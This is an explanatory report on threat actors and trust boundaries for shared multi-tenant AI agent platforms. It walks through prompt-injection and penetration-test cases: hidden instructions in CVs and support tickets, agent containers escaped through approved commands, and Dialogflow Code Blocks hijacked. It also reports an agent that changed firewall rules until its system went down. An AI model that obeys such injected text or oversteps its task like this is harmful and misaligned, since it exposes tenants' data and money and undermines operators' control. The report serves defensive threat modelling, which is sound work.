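# Who can attack a shared AI agent platform: tenant insiders, tool publishers, model changes and operators

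## What a shared agent platform is and who holds which access

A shared, or multi-tenant, agent platform runs AI agents for several customer organisations on common infrastructure. Each customer organisation is a tenant, and its data and agents should be inaccessible to the other tenants. "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses the term in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) for a system that uses external tools to pursue goals for a user. At the centre of each agent is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The software around the model turns some of that output into actions.

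The platform operator is the company that runs the platform, together with its staff and contractors. It usually buys much of what it offers from other companies. The upstream model provider is the company whose model the platform's agents call. A tool is a function or service that an agent can call to read data or take an action, such as searching a mailbox or sending a payment. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads and follows. A tool publisher is whoever releases and updates a tool or skill that agents on the platform use.

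*Agyn* (2026) presents an open-source shared agent platform of the same name and compares it with AWS Bedrock AgentCore, Claude Managed Agents, Google AX and kagent. Only Agyn has every feature in the comparison, but its developers did the scoring, and their table uses one symbol for both "partial support" and "unknown". The table is more useful as a list of questions for vendors, such as whether tool servers and credentials are isolated, than as a ranking.

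Operators share infrastructure because separate copies are expensive. In *Securing the Agent*, Red Hat engineers Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out that N tenants using M models need N × M model endpoints if each tenant has a separate stack, but only M if they share one.

A hypothetical platform, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, has 40 tenants and 600 agents, an average of 15 agents per tenant. The agents use one upstream model and 120 tools from 35 publishers. Twelve operator staff have production access, which lets them into the live systems that hold customers' data. If each tenant had its own stack, the tenants would need 40 model endpoints instead of one.

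### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an accounts clerk at one of the 40 tenants asks an agent to check a supplier's invoice against the contract and schedule the payment if the two match.

The clerk's employer decides who has an account and what role it carries. When she logs in, an identity provider (the system that checks logins) issues a signed token as proof, and the platform maps that token to a tenant. Arceo and Narsing list a correct mapping among the assumptions their whole design depends on. A mistake here puts the clerk in another company's workspace before any model has run.

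Her request goes to the runtime, the shared software that executes agents for all 40 tenants. Within it, a layer that the Frontier Model Forum calls the harness manages prompts, memory, tool access and the order of steps. Some platforms run this agent loop on the customer's machine, which is faster. But as Arceo and Narsing point out, a tampered client can then skip the permission checks, and the operator cannot enforce a rule in code it does not control. The path below assumes the loop runs on the operator's servers.

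Next the harness assembles the context, all the text that the model will receive for this call. The operator and the tenant write the standing instructions, the clerk writes the question, tool publishers write the descriptions of their tools, and the supplier wrote the invoice. The harness may add earlier turns of the conversation, notes from the agent's memory, and passages from a search over the tenant's documents. The operator stores all of this, often in a document index and caches (temporary copies kept for speed) that tenants share. Document search ranks passages by how well they match the question, whether or not the clerk may see them, so the operator has to add a separate permission check. Without one, the top result could be another tenant's contract with the same supplier.

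The platform sends the context to the upstream model provider, and the model returns text that either answers the clerk or names a tool and its arguments (here, perhaps, a contract number). The operator controls what the platform sends, the provider controls the model, and their contract sets what the provider may keep. All 600 agents depend on that one model, so they are all exposed to upstream model drift, which is a change in the served model's behaviour that the operator did not make and may not have been told about. Arceo and Narsing treat the model as a component that may leak anything in its context. The platform must therefore fully separate tenants before it sends the context to the provider.

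Many platforms use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools on a server. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and the latest version is dated 28 July 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In that version, the agent's side of the connection, called the client, can query a server about what it offers before making any other request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server's list gives each tool a name and a schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts. The client sends arguments that fit the schema, the server runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's context. The application that contains the client, called the host in the MCP documentation, controls which connections are allowed and handles consent and user authorisation. On a shared platform, the operator normally owns both the host and the tool registry,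 which lists the tools that agents may use and has 120 entries on the invented platform.

The tool has to run under some identity. A service account is an identity that belongs to software rather than a person and has its own permissions. A delegated token is a credential that lets software act for a named user within stated limits. If the payment tool runs under the clerk's delegated token, the payment system can refuse anything the clerk isn't allowed to do. If it runs under a service account, the payment system can check only that account's permissions, so the clerk's limits don't apply unless another component enforces them. Arceo and Narsing describe using the agent's credentials in place of the user's as a standard weakness of agent deployments.

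Delegated tokens have gaps too. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) require each server to check that a token was issued for use on that server, so a token for the calendar won't work on the payment system. But this check does not determine which tenant's records the holder may read. Tallam (2026) observes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that when one agent hands work to another, the usual method of passing on a user's authority keeps only the last link in the chain of delegation. The payment system can then identify the agent that called it but has no record of how that agent got its authority.

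Tenants share a credential store, where the operator keeps their keys and tokens, and a package service, which supplies the code that tools and skills need. One bad package can end up in many agents. The tool itself may run on its publisher's machines, where the operator sees only its inputs and outputs.

Tallam divides an agent's loop into seven points at which an operator can step in: plan formation, context retrieval, tool selection, argument generation, action commit, output return and the audit record. Tool selection and argument generation are separate because the clerk's agent may be allowed to use the payment tool but not to pay this account. Action commit is when the call leaves the platform. The operator can block the payment until then, but afterwards somebody has to get the money back.

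The tool's result enters the context and the loop starts again. Arceo and Narsing write a run as a series of rounds $(i_k, \phi_k, r_k)$, where $i_k$ is a model call, $\phi_k$ is the tool call it produces and $r_k$ is the response. The run ends when a model call produces no tool call. The clerk's request might take three model calls. The first produces a tool call to fetch the contract, the second produces one to schedule the payment, and the third produces the reply. The invoice text normally stays in the context throughout, so a sentence in it can affect the payment step as easily as the contract lookup.

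The operator also keeps logs of prompts, arguments and results so that incidents can be investigated later. These logs hold a second copy of the tenants' business data, often in one place. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that a system holding user prompts, organisational data and tool keys together attracts attackers. It also advises operators not to give agents write access to logs.

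### Why an agent differs from an ordinary program

Conventional multi-tenant software keeps customers apart by checking credentials. A program names the tenant whose records it wants, and the service returns them only if the program's credential covers that tenant. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy* that this rests on a rarely stated assumption that the program's source code fixes which tenant it will name. An attacker who wants a different tenant's records must change the code or steal the credential.

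The assumption fails for an agent because the model generates the arguments of a tool call from everything in its context, including text written by outsiders. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system and indirect when the agent later retrieves it from a document, web page or tool result. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling a recruitment system to approve him, and the model scoring the CVs acts on it. David C compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can remove the cause of that attack because a database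 engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, since it receives instructions and data as a single run of text and predicts what comes next.

An agent on a shared platform can become what older security theory calls a confused deputy, a program with authority of its own that is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these changes and approvals look like a trusted agent's normal actions, so nobody investigates for some time.

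Baig and colleagues call a language-model agent a *stochastic* deputy if it holds more authority than the current request needs, its choice of which authority to use can vary between identical inputs, and it receives instructions and data together. The usual fix for a confused deputy is to make the program check whose authority it is using, but this requires a program that can reliably tell instructions from data. Testing can put a limit on the failure rate but cannot show that it is zero. If an agent resists 1,000 independent injection attempts, a true failure rate of about 0.3% is still compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 similar emails could expect around three successes, and more if he had found a wording that the testers had not tried.

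David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. His claim is about the model, and designers can still do a lot to protect the system around it. A design called CaMeL turns the user's command into restricted code before any outside text comes in and tracks where each piece of data came from, so a line in an invoice cannot add a step to the plan. Tallam reports that CaMeL completes 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, compared with 84% without it. That seems a modest reduction where the agent can move money. The dependable limits are the ones that hold whatever the model outputs, namely which tools the agent has, what their schemas can express, and what the credential behind them allows.

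### Three meanings of "insider"

Security staff use "insider" to mean someone who already has legitimate access. On a shared agent platform the word has three meanings, and anyone who mixes them up in a risk assessment will assign controls to the wrong organisation.

A tenant insider is someone within a tenant who misuses their legitimate access. The clerk would be one if she used the agent to pay a friend's company. In an example from the agencies' guidance, an employee outside the IT team asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, and does. The tenant hired the insider and can discipline or dismiss them, but the operator may hold the only full record of what they did.

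Employees and contractors of the operator are also insiders, but unlike a tenant's own insiders, they may have production access that reaches every tenant at once. A tenant cannot vet these people and may never know who they are. Many technical defences do not cover them. Arceo and Narsing, for example, make the server process their trust boundary, run all of their checks inside it, and leave operator staff with infrastructure access out of scope.

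The third use refers to software. Both the Australian Signals Directorate and the Frontier Model Forum describe agents as possible insider threats, since an agent with trusted credentials can copy out data or switch off defences while it appears to work normally. The agent doesn't need a motive, because an outsider may be steering it through injected text, or it may have taken a badly worded request too far. The response is to revoke the credential and find out whose text was in the context, and background checks are irrelevant. Below, "tenant insider" always means a person, and an agent that misuses its credentials is called a compromised or misdirected agent.

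### Where the trust boundaries lie

A trust boundary separates two parties when one should not have to rely on the other's good behaviour. The invented platform has six important ones.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who controls the far side | Size on the invented platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's users and the platform | Logins, requests, agent settings | The tenant | 40 tenants |
| One tenant and another | Nothing, if the operator's checks work | The other tenant | 40 tenants on one runtime, with common stores and caches |
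| Outside content and an agent's context | Emails, documents, web pages | Whoever wrote the text | Up to 600 agents |
| Platform and tool publishers | Arguments and tokens go out; results, descriptions and updates come in | The publisher | 120 tools, 35 publishers |
| Platform and upstream model provider | Context goes out; tool choices and answers come in | The provider | 1 model behind 600 agents |
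| Operator staff and live systems | Administrative commands, software releases, stored data | The operator | 12 people |

The last column is only a starting point for estimating reach, meaning the tenants, agents or records that one actor or stolen credential can affect without another safeguard failing. For example, the 35 publishers average between three and four tools each, but a publisher with a single tool that every tenant has installed can affect all 40 tenants, while one with ten tools used by a single tenant can affect only that tenant.

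The boundary between tenants is also weaker than it looks in a table, because it may consist only of checks in software that both tenants use. Baig and colleagues draw the equivalent boundary in their own design as a dashed line and name three ways around it: another tool that skips the check, direct access to the database, and an identity field that the agent can rewrite. A reviewer with a boundary diagram should look for those routes first.

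## Listing the actors and comparing their access and motives

An analyst can make a first draft of the list of actors by writing down who controls the far side of each of the six trust boundaries and who could pose as them, for example with a stolen password. People with different access need separate rows even if they have the same employer. The accounts clerk can ask an agent to pay an invoice, but her company's administrator can change which tools that agent has.

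A row describes a position that different people can occupy. An outsider who steals the clerk's password gets all of her access, but he may not know what a normal payment looks like at her company, and her employer cannot dismiss him. He therefore starts in the outsider's row, with the password among the things he must still obtain.

For each actor, the analyst records starting access, what else the actor must obtain, motive, reach, and who could notice. The second entry is often the most useful to a designer, because each thing the actor still needs is a place to stop the attack. If the actor needs nothing more, the operator can only limit the damage and make sure someone notices it. The entry for who could notice should name an organisation, because a tenant, the operator and a publisher hold different records.

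*SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), lists seven attacker goals. It classes higher privileges, a lasting foothold and a compromised supply chain as enablers, which attackers want because they make something else possible. Data theft, wasted resources and fraud are outcomes. The motive column should contain outcomes, because a reviewer can't tell from "wants administrator access" whether the attacker will stop after one forged payment or spend months copying contracts.

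Some misuse involves no break-in. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) separates a malicious adversary, who wants to steal data or cause destruction, from an abusive one, who uses an agent's permitted tools for a purpose its owner never approved. A clerk who has the contract agent draft documents for her side business is abusive in this sense, and her requests will pass every permission check.

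| Actor | Starting access | Must still obtain | Likely motives | Reach on the invented platform | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant insider | A login, a role and the agents that role may use | Nothing to misuse the role; an agent with wider permissions to exceed it | Money, a grievance, data for a new employer | 1 tenant, about 15 agents | The tenant's managers, with help from the operator's logs |
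| Hostile tenant | Administrator rights in its own workspace, where it can build agents and upload documents | A flaw in tenant separation to read others' data; nothing to use its agents against outsiders | A competitor's data, fraud | 1 tenant, or all 40 if separation fails | The operator and any outside victims |
| Tool publisher | The descriptions, results and updates of its own tools | An installation or an accepted update, and data or tokens worth having | Data, money; after a break-in, whatever the intruder wants | 1 to 40 tenants, depending on who installed the tool | The operator, if it compares versions and watches outgoing data |
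| Upstream model provider | All context the platform sends, and control of every answer | Nothing to read the context; an agent with a suitable tool to act | Commercial use of data; theft by an employee or intruder | 40 tenants, 600 agents | The operator for changed answers; nobody on the platform for copied data |
| Operator staff | Production access, held by 12 people | Often nothing; sometimes a colleague's approval | Money, a grievance, pressure from someone else | 40 tenants | Colleagues, if the culprit cannot edit the logs |
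| Outsider who can only place text | An email, document or web page that an agent may read | An agent that reads the text, a model that follows it and a permission worth using | Payment fraud, data theft | 1 agent per email; more if many agents read the same page | Whoever checks the result; the operator, through tool-call logs |

A hostile tenant is a customer organisation that misuses the platform, and its victims may be outside the platform. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reports that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. Like honest customers, such groups choose hosted services because access is easy and the models are the best available. Tenant separation does not prevent attacks on outsiders. The vendor has the best chance of noticing them because it logs each model run against an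 account.

The operator holds much of the evidence about every actor on the list, including itself. If an analyst leaves operator staff off the list, nobody will ask whether the people under suspicion can edit the logs. A row called "prompt injection" is also a sign of a poor list, because prompt injection is a technique that an outsider, a clerk and a tool publisher can all use, each with different access.

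### What access changed in IBM's first test

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two authorised attempts by an IBM Research team to break into proprietary agent products in 2025. The first target was an assistant that fixes bugs in code repositories hosted on GitHub. Someone reports a bug by opening an "issue", and the repository's owner adds a special tag to call the assistant. The assistant copies the repository to its own servers, and its agents read the issue and the code and suggest a fix. If the owner has turned on editing, other agents write the fix and submit it for review.

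The team compared two attackers. A contributor could view the code and create issues but could not change the repository. An owner could also change code, upload files and tag issues. On the shared agent platform, the contributor resembles an outsider who can only place text, and the owner resembles a tenant's user.

The contributor could corrupt the assistant's advice by inventing an error report. When the report disagreed with the code, the assistant often relied on the report. Instructions in the issue could also make the assistant edit its own working copy to match the invented error, so its proposed fix was based on an inaccurate view of the program.

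The contributor could also take over the servers where the assistant ran. The developers let the assistant run only approved system commands, but several of these had little-known features that could run other programs. The testers used these features to run their own code and connect the assistant's container, the supposedly isolated space it worked in, to a machine they controlled. From the container, they could reach internal cloud storage with copies of the repositories registered with the assistant.

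An owner could reach the same servers by putting a script in the repository and telling the assistant to run it. The owner could also tag the issue, while the contributor had to wait for someone else to tag it. This extra access made the attack easier, but the weak container gave both attackers access to the same storage. In the team's second test, ordinary users of an agent-building service could also run code on its servers.

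The contributor could also practise the attack beforehand. The assistant was open to the public and posted detailed comments even after a failed injection, so an attacker could refine the wording on a repository he owned before trying it on someone else's. If a shared agent platform has open sign-up, an outsider can similarly become a tenant by buying a subscription, and the outsider's row should include that option.

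These results show that the paths existed, but Eykholt and colleagues give no success rates. They worked on an isolated pre-production copy. They also had the source code and an infrastructure diagram, which they say sped up the work but weren't necessary.

The developers had relied on user approval, reasoning that an owner who tagged an issue was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But the owner tagged the issue before the agent had chosen any action, so there was nothing specific to approve. The owner also saw GitHub's formatted page, which can hide text that the agent read in the raw version. Reviewing the finished fix could not prevent the server takeover, because the injected commands ran while the agent was still working on the issue.

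In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) also warn that adding an approval dialog does not establish meaningful human control. A more useful dialog would show the exact action and its arguments after the agent has chosen them and before the action takes effect.

The agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address, and the hosting environment's tools for spotting unusual behaviour also failed to flag them. An analyst who had listed "security monitoring" under "who could notice" would have been wrong for both attackers.

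### Whom published threat models leave out

A threat model states which attackers a design is meant to withstand, and any guarantee covers only those attackers. Research papers often describe attackers by what they know about the system instead of their position in it. In the table of 22 attack studies compiled by Baek and colleagues, the attacker column contains only the letters B, G and W, apparently for black-, grey- and white-box knowledge. Thirteen studies are marked only B. IBM's contributor and owner would both get a B, although only one of them could upload a script.

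The designs by Arceo and Narsing and Tallam include lists of adversaries by position, and three other papers allow a wider comparison. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes controls for agents that administer Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that turns each user request into a short-lived certificate and checks tool calls against it. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses threats to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

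| Actor | Arceo and Narsing | Tallam | Podala Narasimha | Zhu and Wang | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant insider | Not listed separately | Yes, including people with elevated authority | Low-privilege users only | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Hostile tenant | Yes | Not listed separately | Not listed | Only through a certificate moved between tenants | Yes |
| Tool publisher | Only a faulty tool | Yes | Yes | Misleading tool descriptions, but not dishonest adapters | Yes |
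| Upstream model provider | Model untrusted; provider not listed | Not listed | Model untrusted; provider's service out of scope | Model untrusted; provider not listed | Model and its servers trusted |
| Operator staff | Excluded | In part | Not listed; control systems trusted | Configuration mistakes only | Not listed; core software and host trusted |
| Outsider who places text | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
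| Harm without an attacker | A faulty tool | Inaccurate model output excluded | Yes | Yes | Described, but not on the adversary list |

Arceo and Narsing make the firmest claim, that no tenant's query will return another tenant's documents. They tested it with 300 cross-tenant queries and 90 injection attempts in each configuration, and nothing leaked when their access check was on. They assume, among other things, that a document's ownership label never changes and that the database applies tenant filters faithfully. An operator employee with infrastructure access could change the label or read the database directly. On the invented platform, the guarantee therefore covers queries from the 40 tenants but not the actions of the 12 staff.

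The paper also excludes side channels, which are indirect signals such as response times. A tenant might learn from an unusually fast reply that another tenant had recently asked the same question. The measured leakage would still be zero, because the test counts only unauthorised passages that a search returns. The paper lists a faulty tool as an adversary, but the reported experiments cover retrieval, injection and speed, so the part of its claim about tools has less evidence.

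Tallam lists insiders with elevated authority. In Tallam's design, an agent has only the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of delegation, so an agent working for a finance manager cannot do more than the manager could. This limit alone will not expose a manager who uses genuine payment rights to pay a friend. Tallam also assumes that the component that makes every access decision is sound, and excludes its compromise from the threats the design addresses. The design therefore does not claim to protect against an operator engineer who can rewrite that component's rules, even though that engineer is an insider with elevated authority.

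Podala Narasimha assumes that the attacker already controls the agent's tool choices and arguments, so the framework's claimed protection does not depend on how well the model resists injection. But the design trusts the cluster's control systems, policy software and identity provider. It therefore protects against a low-privilege insider such as the clerk, but not against an administrator who can change those systems. The model provider can also read what agents send it, because the network rules must allow connections to the model. Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates, so the framework's broad list of adversaries does not yet show that its controls stop them.

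Zhu and Wang guarantee that a user's request can narrow an agent's standing permissions but never widen them. Limiting the agent to what the user asked for is harder and depends on adapters, the programs that connect the gateway to each application and declare what a call will do. If an adapter declares a harmless read and then makes a payment, the gateway has approved only the read. Zhu and Wang exclude dishonest adapters, so on a platform where the 35 publishers write their own, the claim would not cover deliberate deception by any of them.

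Deng and colleagues assume that the model and the servers running it are trusted, so their analysis does not cover a hostile or compromised model provider. Few of these lists include the platform's own staff as attackers, although *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware-protected computing, makes a malicious infrastructure operator its main adversary.

A reviewer can check a vendor's guarantee against the actor table by assuming each actor in turn is hostile and asking whether the guarantee still holds. If it doesn't, the vendor should be able to name the separate control that protects against that actor.

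### Whether drift belongs among the actors

Upstream model drift can cause an unintended wrong payment, and published threat models classify such harm differently. Podala Narasimha includes "benign failure" among five adversary capabilities. Zhu and Wang's list of "adversaries and failure sources" includes model error and misconfiguration. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) lists nonmalicious faults separately and includes a change of model among them. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a multi-tenant system for coding agents, likewise separates attacks from hazards such as two agents overwriting each other's work.

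Drift is worth including because it threatens the same assets as attackers do, and many of the same controls limit it. Deng and colleagues describe an agent that was asked for a routine security inspection and went on to change firewall rules and restart services until nobody could reach the system. An attacker might have wanted the same result, and in either case an agent without permission to change the firewall could not have produced it. Listing drift also means that somebody has to take responsibility for it.

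*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) supports a broad list of actors for similar reasons. It argues that classifying threats by attack type misplaces harmful behaviour that a model acquires in training, and it lists the attacker's position for that threat as "None". An analyst who looks only for attackers will miss both training flaws, which may be present from the first day, and drift, which arrives when the served model changes.

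The case against listing model drift as an actor is that half of the actor table doesn't apply to it. Drift has no motive, so the analyst cannot use motive to predict where it will cause harm, and neither prosecution nor dismissal will deter it. It also doesn't search for weaknesses. If a changed model mishandles 0.3% of ordinary invoices, the operator can estimate the number of errors from the number of invoices. But an attacker who finds one invoice that the model mishandles will send more like it, and the old failure rate will no longer predict the losses.

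The controls do not overlap completely either. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can repeat actions or overstep their limits even when every input is harmless. Filtering inputs and hardening prompts cannot fix this alone, so the operator also needs to limit what the agent does while it runs.

Drift is also harder for tenants to notice. Suppose each of the 600 agents makes 50 tool calls a day, or 30,000 in total, and a model change raises the share of wrong calls from 0.1% to 0.3%. Daily errors across the platform rise from 30 to 90. The average tenant goes from fewer than one error a day to just over two, which it could easily mistake for chance. The operator can see all 60 extra errors, but only if it can recognise a wrong call.

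Drift is better kept in the same document as the actors but in a separate table, with "trigger" in place of "motive". Its trigger is a change to the served model or its settings, it reaches all 600 agents, and the operator is most likely to notice it. The upstream model provider stays in the actor table because it is a company that makes decisions, and a contract can require it to give notice before it changes the model.

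## Insiders within a customer organisation

A tenant insider starts with a valid login, and agents can let them reach more than their employer intended. Suppose the finance manager at the accounts clerk's company builds an agent to answer budget questions. He connects it to the payroll folder with his own credentials (the agent's maker credentials) and shares it with 30 colleagues, including the clerk. The clerk can't open the payroll folder, but she can ask the agent what her colleagues earn. Her request passes the folder's permission check because the check covers only the manager's credentials.

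An insider with the right to edit agents could influence other people's work. If she changes the instructions of an agent that checks suppliers, every colleague who uses it gets answers based on her version. They have no reason to look for a change, because the agent has the same name and appears in the same place as before.

Agents can also make it hard to tell who did something. If the payment tool runs under a service account, the payment system's log will record that the accounts agent made a payment, but not which of its 30 users asked for it. The operator's logs may link the payment to the user, but the customer organisation has to ask for them before the operator deletes them.

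### Using an administrator's access through a support ticket

An insider can use someone else's authority even when an agent has no maker credentials. In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's software, which companies use to handle internal requests such as IT support tickets.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One reads and summarises support tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. He then made an account for an ordinary employee who could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. From this account he opened a ticket, and in its description he instructed any agent that read it to copy the description of a confidential ticket into this one, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do so alone.

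When the administrator ran the first agent on the ticket, the software passed part of the work to the record-management agent, which copied the confidential text into the employee's ticket, where he could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and, where the system could send email, to send records out of the company.

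Now Assist agents run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, unless the tenant configures them otherwise. This is usually a good design, and it would have kept the clerk out of the payroll folder. Here it helped the attacker, because the person who started the conversation was an administrator with access to both tickets. The permission checks correctly allowed the administrator's access, but they did not account for who had written the text the agent was following.

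Default settings let the two agents work together. Both models that ServiceNow offered supported agent discovery, the feature that lets one agent find another. Agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, where other agents could find them unless someone turned this off. Costello recommends a separate team for each task, and a supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action, for any tool that can change records or send email. He says the attack succeeds only when tools run without that review. For this review to work, the screen would still have to show the administrator the text that the agent was about to insert.

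ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that it wasn't a bug in the AI, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025). A tenant therefore has to change the settings itself rather than wait for a patch. AppOmni gives no success rate, and it sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack. The test is good evidence that the attack path existed, but it gives little indication of how often an insider would succeed.

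### One edit permission in Google's Dialogflow CX

The ServiceNow attack needed an administrator to run an agent on the right ticket. An insider who can edit an agent may not need anyone's help. The security company Varonis shows this in *Rogue Agent* (2026), named after a flaw it found in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer-service chatbots and voice agents.

Dialogflow developers write an agent's workflow in a "playbook", which can include Python code in Code Blocks. Google runs this code on its own servers. Customers group their agents and other cloud resources into projects. Within a project, all the agents that used Code Blocks ran them in one shared environment, which the customer could not see inside or control.

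To add a Code Block, a developer needed only the `dialogflow.playbooks.update` permission. The developer's code could affect every agent in the project, even if an administrator had limited this permission to one agent. Varonis found no restrictions on what the Python code could do, and it could change system files in the shared environment, including one that ran all the agents' Code Blocks.

An attacker could therefore add a Code Block to one agent and use it to replace that file with an altered copy. From then on, the altered copy ran whenever any of the agents used a Code Block. It could read whole conversations, send them to an outside server and make a chatbot post the attacker's messages. In Varonis's example, a chatbot asks a customer to log in again, and the attacker collects the password.

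The attacker could then put the original Code Block back, so the Dialogflow console would look normal while the altered file kept running. Google's customer logs did not record the replacement of the file or the code inside it.

The environment also had unrestricted internet access. Some customers had set up a Google security perimeter to stop data leaving their projects, but the Code Blocks ran outside it. Varonis could also obtain a token for one of Google's own service accounts, though that account had few privileges.

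Varonis reported the flaw to Google in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the problem in June, and Varonis published its account on 7 July. Varonis tested its proof of concept only in its own Google Cloud environment. There are no known victims, and The Hacker News reports that Google found no sign of real use, though this is somewhat less reassuring because the attack does not leave good logs.

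The Hacker News reports that nobody assigned the flaw a CVE, the public identifier many companies use to track vulnerabilities. A tenant that follows only CVE lists would have missed it.

Rogue Agent involved no prompt injection, so a more resistant model would not have helped. The mistake was treating permission to run code as permission to edit content. If an average tenant's 15 agents all ran code in one such environment, an employee with edit rights on one agent could have taken over all of them. Analysts should therefore check what an edit can contain before estimating how much an editor could control.

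The Hacker News describes a malicious insider or a compromised developer account as the realistic attacker. The employer would have to cut off the account in either case, but if the developer were malicious, it would also have to examine everything else that person had built.

### Theft, fraud, sabotage and carelessness leave different traces

Researchers in the CERT insider-threat programme at Carnegie Mellon University have collected more than 3,000 insider cases since 2001. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on these cases and treats theft of intellectual property, fraud and sabotage as separate scenarios, each with its own pattern of facts. Agents change where an investigator should look for all three.

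Insiders who stole data in the CERT collection most often took it by email (141 incidents), followed by removable media (90) and paper (80). Companies therefore watch for large attachments and USB drives. But an employee who asks an agent to summarise 200 contracts can write down the prices from her screen without downloading a single file. The best trace is the platform's record of which documents the agent retrieved for her, if the operator keeps one. If a buyer who normally asks about five suppliers a week suddenly asks about 80, her manager should ask her why, although she may just have a new project.

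Fraud leaves a trace outside the platform because the money has to be sent to an account. If the clerk tells the payment agent that a supplier has changed banks, the new account number will be in the payment record even if the agent's log is poor. An investigator can compare it with the contract, or telephone the supplier on a number from an older document. Proving who gave the instruction is harder. The payment record may contain only the agent's name, so the investigator needs the conversation, the tool call and the payment to share an identifier.

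Sabotage damages data or stops a service. In the CERT collection, the most common method was changing critical data, with 135 incidents, compared with 91 for deleting it. A deletion is usually obvious, but a small change to an agent's instructions might go unnoticed for months. For instance, an employee could raise the amount below which a purchasing agent skips a price check. Comparing the old and new instructions reveals the change, but a saboteur can restore the original after the damage is done, so the platform has to keep every version with the name of the person who made it.

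Careless misuse is different because the employee often makes no attempt to hide it. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, convenience was a motive in 60% of breaches involving misuse of access, against 33% for money and 4% for a grudge. A typical example is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. A careless employee might also share a useful agent with the whole company and forget that it still has his credentials, as the finance manager did on a smaller scale.

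Some careless use happens outside the platform, so the operator has no record of it. Verizon found that 67% of people who used AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts. Source code was the type of data they most often submitted to outside AI tools. Senior staff can do this too. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. To detect such use, the tenant has to monitor its own devices and network.

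### How often insiders misuse their access

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. People inside the victim organisation were involved in 12% of them, mostly through honest mistakes. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, or about 3% of the total, down from 7% in the previous report and 8% in the one before. The fall may partly reflect changes in which organisations contributed data and how well they could detect insiders.

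These figures don't measure how often employees misuse agents. Verizon classifies an incident by who caused it (an outsider, an insider or a business partner) and by the kind of action, such as hacking, misuse or error. An employee who emails a customer list to himself and one who gets an agent to email it would both count as insiders misusing their access. The breakdown of these insiders by job covers only 89 breaches, 54% of which involved ordinary users. The data also stop in October 2025, so they miss a year of growth in agent use.

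Verizon's 3% is the share of breaches caused by deliberate misuse, so it also doesn't give the probability that a tenant will have such a breach. If the 40 tenants on the invented platform had ten breaches between them in a year, the expected number caused by deliberate misuse would be 0.3. But nothing in Verizon's figures supports the assumption of ten, and the result depends entirely on it.

*Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026), a study sponsored by the security company DTEX, reports much higher numbers. Malicious insiders caused an average of 6.3 incidents per organisation, and negligent employees caused 13.8. All 354 organisations in the study had already had at least one material insider incident, according to Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 6.3 by 40 tenants and expect 252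 malicious incidents a year. The study is more useful for comparing carelessness with malice than for estimating how many companies have either problem.

The CERT collection provides no rate. Gardner and colleagues include only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) similarly warns that an earlier version of the data covered only detected incidents. If agents make misuse harder to trace to a person, fewer of those cases will enter such a collection.

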